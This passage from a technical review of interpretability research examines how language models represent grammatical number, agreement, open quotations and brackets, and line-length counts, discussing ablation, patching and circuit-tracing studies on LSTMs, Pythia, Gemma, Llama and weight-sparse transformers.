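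The two accounts are compatible, since Gemma's broad features for word type may fade after the early layers while narrower ones continue to encode part of speech, as they do in Llama. But the studies used different models and dictionaries, and nobody has traced both kinds of feature in the same model.

Relations between words appear in later layers. The structural probes of Vigneaux and colleagues worked best a little past the middle of GPT-2 and BERT, but after only 8 of the 28 layers in GPT-J-6B. Probes on deeper layers of BERT were also more likely to find links between distant words. This would be expected if a model combines neighbouring words into phrases before connecting the phrases, but the probes show only where the links become readable, not which layers compute them.

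## Experiments that add or remove grammatical features

A feature can be active on every plural noun and still have no effect on the verb the model predicts. In "the men in the park are", a feature at "men" might help the model predict "are", help it predict "they" in the next sentence, or do nothing. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by comparing the feature with annotated text, because it has the same strength in all of them. They therefore change the feature's strength while the model is running and measure how the next-token probabilities change.

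Subject-verb agreement suits these experiments because the correct verb form in English is usually clear. The verb must be "are" after "the men in the park" and "is" after "the man in the park". A model that copied the number of the last noun, "park", would get the first phrase wrong.

### Ablation, steering and patching

In ablation, researchers set a feature to zero or to its average strength. If the model no longer gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the men in the park", that result depended on the feature. In steering, they strengthen a feature, often beyond any level it reaches in ordinary text. If the model then continues "the man in the park" with "are", the feature can produce a plural verb, but the model may not normally use it for that.

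Patching uses more realistic values. Researchers run the model on "the man in the park" and record a feature's strength at "man". They then run it on "the men in the park", give the feature the recorded strength at "men", and leave everything else at that token alone. The effect is

effect = m(with the patched strength) − m(without it)

where m measures the model's preference, for example ln P("are") − ln P("is"). Suppose "are" has a probability of 20% and "is" has 2%, so that m is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the patch makes the two verbs equally likely, m falls to 0 and the effect is −2.3.

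A dictionary never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so swapping in the reconstruction would change more than the chosen feature. To avoid this, researchers can edit the original activation along the feature's direction d:

new x = x + (new strength − old strength) · d

Patching thousands of features individually requires thousands of runs of the model. Attribution patching takes less computation because it only estimates each effect, by multiplying the change in the feature's strength by the slope of m, meaning how fast m changes with the feature. The estimate can be wrong when the slope isn't constant. Suppose m rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat, and a patch lowers the feature from 3 to 0. The slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although m actually falls by 1. The average slope between 3 and 0 is ⅓, which gives the correct answer of −1.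 In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) averaged the slope over ten points and found that this was much more accurate in the earliest layers.

Gradient-based shortcuts can still miss important features. In one set of sentences, Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one plural-noun feature using gradients, but two others also had strong effects under full patching. The shortcut also missed important features in larger models, where they had to test every feature individually.

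### Number units and agreement circuits

Ablation had already located grammatical number in an older kind of network, the LSTM, which reads one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of an LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and counted how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Zeroing either of two units had an unusually large effect on accuracy, number 776 for plural subjects and number 988 for singular ones.

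| Example | Intact model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | Little change | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | Little change |

("Little change" means a drop of less than 10 percentage points.)

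Guessing would give 50%, so removing the right unit left the model no better than guessing on sentences where the two nouns differed in number. The same ablations had little effect when the verb came straight after the subject or after one or two adverbs. Other units carried number over these short distances, but they encoded the number of the most recent noun. When Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on those other units to read the subject's number, its AUC fell to about zero at the second noun, meaning it was wrong almost every time.

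The two special units work as memory cells. An LSTM updates the content C of each cell at every word:

C_new = f · C_old + i · (new candidate value)

Here f and i are values between 0 and 1. When the network reads the subject, i is high and the cell stores the subject's grammatical number. Afterwards, f stays near 1 and i drops towards 0, so "cars" can't overwrite the number stored for "boy". Another unit, 1150, tracks whether a phrase separates the subject from its verb and has strong connections to the two units that store grammatical number. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) notes that the activity of one such unit consistently tracked the link between the main subject and its verb across different constructions.

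Marks and colleagues looked for circuits of features in a transformer, Pythia-70M. Their sentences ranged from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". They kept the features with the largest effects on the verb, set all the others to their averages, and calculated how much of the model's agreement behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

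m(nothing) is measured with every feature set to its average. A circuit scores 1 if it behaves like the full model and 0 if it does no better than this baseline.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while half of it required about 1,500 neurons. Most nodes are single features at one position in the sentence, but some are reconstruction errors, the part of an activation that the dictionary missed. An error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron, so the comparison favours the features. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance collapsed. They also count a single entry of any of the model's vectors, including the residual stream, as a neuron, so their result doesn't directly contradict Arora and colleagues, who argue that circuits are sparse in neurons too.

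For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues examined a smaller circuit of 86 nodes, with a faithfulness of 0.21. In one of its two routes, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number information to the end of that clause or phrase, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases like "near the cars" overlaps heavily with this one, so the model seems to process the two constructions similarly.

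### From "men" to "are" in Pythia-70M

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced grammatical number through the same model in more detail. They trained dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP step, on the embeddings, and on the output matrix W_U. In their notation, 0:mlp:134 is feature 134 of the MLP in layer 0, "attn" stands for attention, "we" for the embeddings, and "wu" for the output matrix.

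They patched features in pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of one noun, as in "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They measured the effect with B, which combines the log ratios of singular to plural forms for 367 verbs. The ratio for a single pair, such as "is" and "are", would also reflect other choices, such as whether the model is about to produce "is running". B gives more weight to verbs that the model is likely to use, and it penalises patches that change how likely the model is to produce a verb at all.

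The strength of a feature's effect is the share of the difference between the two sentences that patching reproduces. For a patch that makes the plural sentence more singular,

strength = (B after the patch − B plural) / (B singular − B plural)

For example, let B be 2 for "the man in the park" and −2 for "the men in the park". Suppose that setting a feature in the plural sentence to its strength in the singular sentence raises B from −2 to 0. The patch then has a strength of 2/4, or 0.5. The same formula with singular and plural swapped measures how well a patch makes the singular sentence plural.

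In "the men in the park", the path from noun to verb looks roughly like this:

1. At "men", the embedding already contains several plural-noun features. The first MLP adds others, including 0:mlp:134.
2. Attention carries the number to "park", the last token, by two routes. One goes there directly. The other stops at "in", the token after the subject, where it raises 2:attn:4007 and lowers 2:attn:1119. The first promotes 4:attn:429 and the second inhibits it, so both changes make 4:attn:429 more active at the later tokens. This is the feature that best fits the description "plural matrix subject", since it marks the number of the main clause's subject on words that come after it.
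3. At "park", 4:attn:429 and another feature, 5:attn:966, promote plural verbs. The plural signal also suppresses wu:3016, which favours singular verbs such as "is" and "includes" by default.

The three kinds of feature don't form a simple chain, because the direct route bypasses 4:attn:429, but patching shows that the first and last are connected. In sentences with a relative clause, changing 0:mlp:134 at the subject from its plural value to its singular value moved 5:attn:966 at the last token an average of 75% of the way to its own singular value. Surprisingly, suppressing the singular default mattered more than promoting plural verbs.

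The longer route also helps explain some agreement errors. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but 4:attn:429 is still active because "lawyers" is plural. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from the last token in sentences like this, the model's preference for singular verbs increased. This evidence is unusually good because the same feature accounts for both a correct behaviour and a specific mistake.

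### Grammatical features that are divided by meaning

Several plural-noun features in Pythia-70M are active on different kinds of noun. Feature we:108 is most active on words for people and groups of people, such as "women", "voters", "legislators" and "politicians". Feature we:1173 is most active on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and we:365 on words related to art, religion and communication, such as "songs", "saints" and "journalists".

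Each of these features clearly affects agreement. In the sentences with a prepositional phrase, changing we:108 to its singular strength moved the verb preference 55% of the way from plural to singular. The figures for we:365 and we:1173 were 51% and 50%. A feature that combines grammar with meaning can therefore still have a purely grammatical effect.

This combination makes such features easy to misread. On political text, we:108 would be active on words like "voters" and "politicians", and a reader could reasonably label it a politics feature. When Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features, the researchers often gave labels such as "text about politics" where the common property was grammatical, such as "plural nouns". The annotators still rated the features in the agreement circuit as fairly interpretable, at 62 out of 100 on average, compared with 53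 for random features and 30 for the neurons most important to agreement.

### Features that are active but have no effect on the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov report that only some of the Pythia-70M features that activate on plural nouns affect the verb when altered. This is the clearest reason not to assume that the model uses a feature just because the feature is active.

Those features might still help with something that B doesn't measure, such as choosing between "it" and "they". They might also duplicate one another. If the model produces a plural verb whenever at least one of two features is active, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both changes the verb. Such duplicates are plausible here, because 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 have almost identical connections to later features. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their dictionaries split some features that should have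 stayed whole.

A feature can also have a strong effect that the model doesn't normally rely on. In ordinary sentences with a relative clause, the strength of 4:mlp:961 follows the noun inside the clause. In "The men that the dog sees", it responds to "dog" and not to "men", so it can't be what makes the model continue with "are". Yet raising it at the last token consistently makes plural verbs more likely, so a steering experiment alone would suggest that it handles agreement with the main subject.

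To rule out such cases, Solinsky and Pakhomov also require a feature's ordinary strengths to differ between singular and plural sentences. They measure the difference with Cliff's delta, which is a rescaled AUC:

δ = 2 · AUC − 1

The threshold of 0.7 in either direction corresponds to an AUC of at least 0.85 or at most 0.15. One requirement tests whether the feature normally carries the information, and the other tests whether changing the feature has an effect.

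Even a large effect needs to be compared with the effects of random changes. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for features that attention uses to identify which earlier word is the subject. They chose an attention head (one of several that work in parallel in each layer) that carries much of the plural signal from the subject to the last token, and removed the features of its query vector one at a time. For about 11.0% of the features, removal weakened the connection between 0:mlp:134 and 5:attn:966 by more than half, but the same was true of 11.6% of random directions. They concluded that these dictionaries did not help explain where attention goes.

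*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design with stricter controls. The design uses 32,000 prompts built from ten templates, 40 subjects and 20 intervening nouns. Each prompt has a donor, which switches the subject between singular and plural, and a control, which changes only the intervening noun. For "the man in the park", the donor would be "the men in the park" and the control "the man in the parks". If features carry the subject's number, giving them their strengths from the donor should change the verb, but giving them their strengths from the control should not. The design changes several features together, which helps when features duplicate one another, and compares them with random active features. It also uses different words and templates for choosing features and for testing them.

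Solinsky and Pakhomov seem to have used the same sentences to choose features and to measure their strengths, so the strengths they report are probably somewhat too high.

### Is singular just the absence of plural?

Linguists call a contrast privative when a language marks one value and treats the other as the default. Number in English nouns looks privative, since "dogs" has an ending and "dog" has none. In a binary contrast, each value has its own mark. Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that language models represent number privatively, with plural as the marked value.

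Their main evidence is that nearly all the noun features that affected the verb were stronger on plural nouns. In Pythia-70M, singular-noun features appeared only in a set of 200 sentence pairs with long relative clauses. To see whether the pattern held in larger models, they trained dictionaries on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and patched every feature. They found only one singular-noun feature, we:5548 in Llama, and it appeared only when the verb belonged inside the relative clause.

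They also compared removing plural features with adding them. The table gives the results for the most influential embedding feature in each model.

| Model and feature | Sentence type | Plural to singular | Singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, we:97 | Prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | After a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | Inside a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, we:533 | Prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
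| | After a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | Inside a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, we:440 | Prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | After a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | Inside a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, making a plural sentence singular was easier than the reverse, but in Llama it was harder. The replication therefore supports the finding that singular features are scarce, but not the finding that their effects are asymmetric. It also covers only the first step of the path, because Solinsky and Pakhomov did not trace grammatical number through the later layers of the larger models.

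The asymmetry in Pythia may also arise because plural verbs depend on several plural features being active together. Removing any one of them would then have a large effect, while adding one to a singular noun would have little, whether or not singular nouns have a mark of their own. The listed strengths for verbs after a relative clause suggest such a dependence. Across the eight plural features, they add up to 3.60 for removal and 0.79 for addition. If each feature contributed independently, the removals should add up to about 1 at most, unless other features worked against them.

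The scarcity of singular features could come from the sparse autoencoder. Suppose a model represents number along one direction, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and a dictionary has a feature for each of 1,000 nouns. Each noun feature can include the −1. "Man" then needs one active feature, and "men" needs two, the noun feature and a plural feature of strength 2 that moves −1 to +1. With separate features for singular and plural, every noun would need two. Marking only one number therefore reduces how many features are active, and marking the rarer one, which in English is the plural, reduces it most. The contrast would then look privative in the dictionary, with only the plural marked, even though the model marks both numbers.

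The choice of sentences also matters, since longer clauses did reveal singular features in Pythia. Features that are stronger in singular sentences also appear later in the path, including 2:attn:1119, at the token after the subject, and wu:3016, whose suppression was the most important mechanism for choosing the verb. These features are hard to reconcile with Solinsky and Pakhomov's general claim that features for producing singular verbs are less effective, so the privative account applies at most to nouns.

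The LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues had one unit for singular and one for plural, and the two mirrored each other, so a network trained on English text doesn't necessarily leave the singular unmarked. The LSTM was also worse at tracking singular subjects than plural ones across a noun of the other number. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it fell back on the plural verb form, which is more common because forms like "greet" are also infinitives. Verb frequency would thus make plural the default, so it can't explain why Pythia's default is singular.

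Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that studies of human language processing also find stronger responses to plural nouns, and they think the asymmetry comes from the language. That may be right, but a test without a dictionary would be more convincing. Such a test could use nouns like "sheep", which have the same form in the singular and plural. If singular is the default, "the sheep in the park" should favor singular verbs about as strongly as "the cow in the park" does. If the model marks both numbers, the preference for singular verbs should fall between those for "cow" and "cows". The test would need many such nouns, because "sheep" may be more common as a plural.

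### Grammatical features shared across languages

A feature that represents grammatical number, rather than just a group of English words, might also be active in other languages. Pythia's main feature for plural verbs, wu:2871, promotes "are" and "have" but also French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno". However, this evidence comes only from output weights, which don't show that the feature affects the model's French.

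In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested grammatical features by intervening on them in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, such as gender or tense, they trained a probe on a middle layer. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 features that most affected the probe's output.

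The overlap between two languages' feature sets, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, reached 50%. Two sets of 32 with that overlap share about 21 features. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The results for the two models were similar, so balanced training on many languages does not seem necessary for shared features to form.

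Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated the features that were influential in at least two languages. The average performance of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features accounts for most of what the probes use.

This experiment is partly circular, because Brinkmann and colleagues chose the features for their effect on the probes and then measured how removing them affected the same probes. It shows that the probes rely on shared features but not that the model does, so the researchers also steered the model while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one shared feature by hand for each of tense, gender and number, set it to a multiple of its highest observed strength, and generated 64 translations per setting. They then used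 a probe to check whether the translation had changed, for example from present to past tense.

Adjusting a single feature often changed the translation as intended, while the predictions of probes for the other properties usually stayed the same. This is evidence that the features affect what the model writes in more than one language. For some properties, though, adjusting a single feature often failed. The feature value that worked depended on the language and the property, and was usually outside the range that occurs in real text. Extreme values sometimes made the model repeat one token endlessly. Simpler methods can steer models more precisely, so successful steering alone is not a reason to prefer these features.

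Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translations. They suggest that a model may use different features to recognise a grammatical property and to produce it. This fits the finding that Pythia-70M has separate features for marking plural nouns and for promoting plural verbs.

Some of the shared features were not specific to one property. On average, the sets for two different properties had 13.9% of their features in common, but the sets for singular number and masculine gender had 40.6% in common. Many languages express these two properties together, as French does in "il", so a feature for masculine singular words would be useful to both probes. The overlap also means that the probes found influential features for singular number in Llama-3-8B, whereas Solinsky and Pakhomov found almost none in the embeddings of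 Llama-3.1-8B. Both results can be correct if features specific to singular number appear only after the first layers, or if the probes rely on features that the model doesn't use for agreement in English.

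## How models keep track of open quotations and brackets

Closing a quotation resembles subject-verb agreement, since an earlier token determines a later one. But the two tokens can be much further apart, and one quotation can contain another. To close quotations correctly, a model has to track whether a quotation is open, which mark opened it, and how many others are open around it.

This sentence has two levels of quotation:

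He said, "She yelled 'Stop' and ran."

| Latest text | Marks still open | Depth | Mark that closes the innermost quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He said, | None | 0 | None |
| `"` | `"` | 1 | `"` |
| She yelled | `"` | 1 | `"` |
| `'` | `"` `'` | 2 | `'` |
| Stop | `"` `'` | 2 | `'` |
| `'` | `"` | 1 | `"` |
| and ran. | `"` | 1 | `"` |
| `"` | None | 0 | None |

(As before, the table treats each mark as its own token.)

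A programmer would usually keep track of open quotations and brackets with a stack, a list that gains an entry at each opening mark and loses its latest entry at each closing mark. Straight quotation marks make the task harder because the same character opens and closes a quotation. In 'Stop', the second mark closes a quotation only because the first opened one, and the same character in "don't" is an apostrophe.

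Sometimes a model only needs to track the nesting depth, which for brackets is the number opened so far minus the number closed. Depth also determines the closing mark of a quotation in American English, which normally uses double marks outside and single marks inside. But in Python code, either mark can open a string (a piece of text in quotation marks), so the model has to keep track of which one did.

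### A memory cell in an LSTM

Researchers found a unit that tracks open quotations years before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs on either *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel's source code to predict text one character at a time. They coloured each character of a passage by the activity of one memory cell. One cell was active inside quotations, and others were active inside comments or the condition of an "if" statement. The activity of another cell increased with the code's indentation.

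The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, even though training traced each error back through at most 100 characters and so could not directly teach the network to remember anything for longer. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short quotations and then generalise to long ones.

An LSTM cell multiplies its old content by f at every step, so f must be very close to 1 for the content to last this long. After 230 characters, only 10% of the original value would remain with f = 0.99, compared with 79% with f = 0.999. Karpathy and colleagues found cells for which f was above 0.9 almost all the time, but a value of 0.9 would erase the memory within a few dozen characters. The network could also renew the value along the way.

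Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off the quotation cell to test whether the LSTM then failed to close quotations, so the only evidence for the cell comes from coloured passages. They did test whether the LSTM as a whole keeps track of opening marks. On the Linux code, they compared the probabilities it gave to closing braces with those from a model limited to the last 20 characters. The LSTM was only slightly better when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew as the distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The LSTM therefore used information from well beyond 20 characters, but its memory became less reliable with distance.

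### A GPT-2 feature for text inside quotations

A transformer can use attention to find the opening mark among earlier tokens, without a memory cell that it updates from token to token. It can also encode "inside a quotation" in the residual stream at every token of the quotation, and a sparse autoencoder might then learn a feature for it.

In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found a feature that is active on text inside quotations, most strongly inside two nested sets of quotation marks, and that raises the probability of the matching closing marks. A complementary feature, 19425, is active once a quotation has closed. If the first feature's activation reliably increases with depth, it alone can represent both whether a quotation is open and how deeply it is nested.

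The dictionaries for GPT-2 small cover layer 8 and passages of 64 tokens. If a quotation opened before the passage began, the model's input would not include the opening mark, so these dictionaries are better suited to short quotations than to long speeches.

A feature can also affect many tokens besides the ones that make sense. To measure this, Gao and colleagues ablated features one at a time and recorded how the score of every vocabulary token changed at the current position and the positions after it, 16 in all. They summarised the changes Δ as an effective number of affected tokens:

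effective number = (sum of |Δ|)² / (sum of Δ²)

If an ablation changed four scores equally and left the rest unchanged, the effective number would be 4. For GPT-2's features, it was typically 10% to 14% of the maximum, compared with about 60% for single entries of the residual stream. Even 10% is about 5,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at each position. A description such as "raises the probability of closing marks" can therefore be correct about a feature's largest effects but leave out most of its small ones.

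### Chains of features that run through the text

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states, and its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. In a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found groups of features that behave similarly. The simplest consists of a single base64 feature, which makes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA" more likely. If the model generates one of these tokens, the feature activates again.

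Two features produce names in the style of `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`, which programmers often use for constants. One is active on words in capitals and the other on underscores:

1. At "ARRAY", the capitals feature is active and makes an underscore more likely.
2. If the model generates an underscore, it activates the underscore feature, which makes more capitals likely.
3. If the model then generates "MAX", the capitals feature is active again, and the cycle repeats.

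A group of four features does something similar for HTML. It can produce an opening tag such as `<div>`, a line break, two tabs and another tag, `<span>`. This description is incomplete even for simple web pages, because it leaves out what happens after the model writes an attribute such as `href`, which introduces a link. These examples come from the smallest dictionary, which has 512 features. In larger dictionaries, the features split and the chains become more complicated.

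The features in these chains affect one another only through the text the model generates. They all belong to the model's only MLP layer, so one can't feed into another while the model processes a token. The capitals feature can influence the underscore feature only by making an underscore more likely, and only if the model then generates one. When the model reads code that a person wrote, the two features still alternate, but only because the capitals and underscores do. The fact that features switch on in a regular order is therefore not evidence that one causes the next.

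Bricken and colleagues also point out that the model learned each of these features to predict the next token in existing text, not to work with the others. The features fit together because real code has regular patterns. The researchers speculate that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on text it has generated itself, could produce features that are adapted to work together.

A chain like this is not enough for quotations. It relies on the latest token, such as an underscore, to show where the model is in the cycle, but "Stop" in the nested example doesn't show that two quotations are open. The model has to get that information from earlier in the text, which a transformer does through attention.

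### The circuit that closes a Python string

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced how attention keeps track of open quotations and brackets in a model designed to be easy to interpret. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged and makes only the description of its activations sparse.

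The models were trained on Python code generated by other language models. In the string task, each prompt contains a string that opens with either `("` or `('`, and the model has to predict whether `")` or `')` closes it. Each combination of a bracket and a quotation mark is a single token in this model's vocabulary. Nothing is nested, so the model needs to store only the type of quotation mark.

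To find the circuit, Gao and colleagues used an algorithm that removes as many nodes as it can while keeping the average loss on the task at 0.15. This loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. A node can be a neuron, one entry of an attention vector, or a place where a component reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. After some removal by hand, the string circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

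1. At the opening token, two neurons in the first MLP become active. One is positive for both types of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, which determines how much attention the token attracts. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, which is the information that attention copies.
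3. At the last token, the head has a constant positive query, so it attends strongly to the opening mark and copies the type from there.
4. A positive result makes `")` more likely, and a negative one makes `')` more likely.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the third step. Attention gives each token a weight proportional to e raised to the power of query times key. Suppose the query is 6, the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at 19 other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 0.96, so the head outputs 0.96 for a double mark and −0.96 for a single one. With 199 other tokens, the output shrinks to 0.67 or −0.67, but the circuit still works on the longer string because the answer depends on the sign, which is still correct.

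### Tests of the string circuit

To test whether their circuits were sufficient, Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside a circuit by fixing it at its average value, and the model could still do the task. To test whether the circuits were necessary, they ablated only the nodes in the circuit, and performance fell sharply. The first test alone could not rule out that the model normally used another circuit for the task.

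They also tested the claim that the query is constant. Over the model's whole training distribution, replacing the query with a fixed number raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation that loses about a sixth of the head's contribution.

A stricter test would replace each node outside the circuit with values it takes on other text, since a fixed average removes variation that the model may depend on. Gao and colleagues report that this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. Another strict requirement is that any two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and the circuits met it only for some tasks. The string circuit is also one of the easiest cases, because its task was one of three that Gao and colleagues chose to study closely partly because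 they seemed simple.

The result of the third step seems to mean the same thing outside the task. In ordinary code, the entry of the residual stream that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings, and near zero elsewhere. This entry is the transformer's version of the LSTM's quotation cell, but it also indicates the type of mark. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it was unusually clean.

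The 12 nodes do not explain why the signal returns to zero when a string closes. An opening mark from an earlier, finished string would also activate the detector and attract attention. Each prompt stops before the string closes, so the task never tests this, and pruning could remove any nodes that handle it without affecting the result. Such nodes probably exist, since the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model and this circuit uses only 9 of them.

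An ordinary sparse autoencoder would need two features for this one signal, because feature strengths are never negative. One would be for text inside double-quoted strings and the other for text inside single-quoted strings, like the opposite pairs of dense features in Gemma 2 2B.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether one or two lists are open. Gao and colleagues are less certain about this circuit, but describe three stages. First, the token `[` activates a set of bracket detectors. Next, an attention head gives every token nearly the same weight, so its output is the average of the detectors over the whole context. Finally, a head in a later layer promotes `]]` only when that average is high enough.

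In this description, the model does not subtract closing brackets from opening ones, and it divides by the length of the text. Both shortcuts should cause errors. The following invented cases use a threshold of 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
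| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

The real model made both kinds of error. When Gao and colleagues put unmatched opening brackets in a comment, the model closed a flat list with `]]`. When they made a nested list very long, it predicted only `]`, and the error varied with the strength of the averaged signal. They tested the long lists on the complete model, so pruning did not cause the failure. Predicting new errors is a stronger test than explaining correct answers, because many mechanisms could give the right answer on short lists.

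Longer text, such as a long list, weakens the signal in both circuits. This matters more for the bracket circuit, which uses the signal's size, than for the string circuit, which uses only its sign. In the bracket task, one node takes three distinct values, for text outside any list, inside one list and inside two, so recording only whether the node is on would lose the nesting depth.

The bracket circuit is also harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to find this circuit without already knowing the task.

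### How far sparse models resemble ordinary ones

Ordinary language models are dense, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero, because training and running a sparse model of similar ability takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. When Gao and colleagues pruned both kinds of model on their 20 tasks, the dense model's circuits were about 16 times larger. A dense model that closes strings in the same way would therefore probably use many more components.

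To connect sparse and dense models, they trained a four-layer sparse model together with small networks, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing four-layer dense model. The sparse model had a string circuit similar to the one above. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, changed the quotation type in the sparse model's representation, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

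This is good evidence that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that affects its output. It is weaker evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse model, because training pushed the sparse model to imitate the dense one. An independently trained sparse model could solve the task differently. The edit also changed only the type of mark, so it did not test whether the dense model has a separate detector that controls where attention goes.

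The bracket errors are more independent evidence. Gao and colleagues found the long-list failure by studying a sparse model trained on its own, then found it in dense models of similar ability. Dense models may therefore also average over the context, but other ways of counting could fail on long lists too.

Individual weights are much harder to interpret in dense models than in sparse ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in sparse models, including a coding model from Gao and colleagues, and used Pythia-70M as a dense comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. The string circuit is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about ordinary models. It shows that a transformer can learn such a simple mechanism from code,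 and researchers can use it to decide which signals to look for in a dense model.

English text is also less regular than Python, where a string must end with the mark that opened it. English has apostrophes, missing closing marks, and quotations that run over several paragraphs with a new opening mark at the start of each. No part of the string circuit handles these cases.

### Line breaks and counts spread over many features

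Some structural information can't be reduced to a few states. For example, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The edition of *War and Peace* that Karpathy and colleagues used has a line break about every 70 characters, and one cell of their LSTM worked as a counter, starting high after each break and gradually falling until the next one.

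Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the same task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from Anthropic. The task is less direct for a transformer that reads tokens, because tokens differ in length and the model has to add up their characters. They found that the model represents the count as a position along a curve in activation space. A dictionary divides this curve among a family of features, each covering part of the range of counts.

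For a simplified example, suppose that there is a feature for every tenth character. Each is strongest at its own position m and fades to zero ten characters away on either side:

strength at count c = max(0, 1 − |c − m|/10)

At character 34, the feature for 30 has a strength of 0.6, the feature for 40 has 0.4, and all the others are off. The weighted average, 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40, gives the exact count of 34. A single feature isn't enough to determine the count, because a strength of 0.6 in the feature for 30 could mean either 26 or 34.

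A model could instead use one direction and let its strength increase with the count. GPT-2 small has something like this for position in a passage. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 dictionaries, one of the two most common features becomes stronger towards the end of the 64-token passage, and the other towards the beginning. But a later component that only multiplies such a signal by a weight will respond steadily more, or steadily less, as the count rises, so it can't respond most strongly at an intermediate count such as 34. With a family of features, it can respond to any part of the range by giving more weight to the features that cover it. This is useful for line breaks, because the model also has to determine whether the next word will fit in the remaining space.

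Other researchers have looked for the same structure in open models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features with hill-shaped responses to line position, like those in the example. It also reports that automated labels often miss these features' role in counting. This is understandable because the words that fall near character 30 have little else in common, and a labelling model that receives short excerpts may not see where the line began. Results may vary between models, though. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which includes Llama-3.1-8B, repeated part of Anthropic's study and reports a difference from the original findings.

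Families like this also complicate experiments on single features. If a researcher ablated the feature for 30 in the example, the model's estimate would be wrong only for counts between 20 and 40. If the test lines usually ended near character 70, the model would still break most of them correctly, and the feature would seem to have no role in the task. To see its role, the researcher would have to ablate the whole family or test lines that end between characters 20 and 40.

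## Experiments that remove punctuation or trace discourse relations

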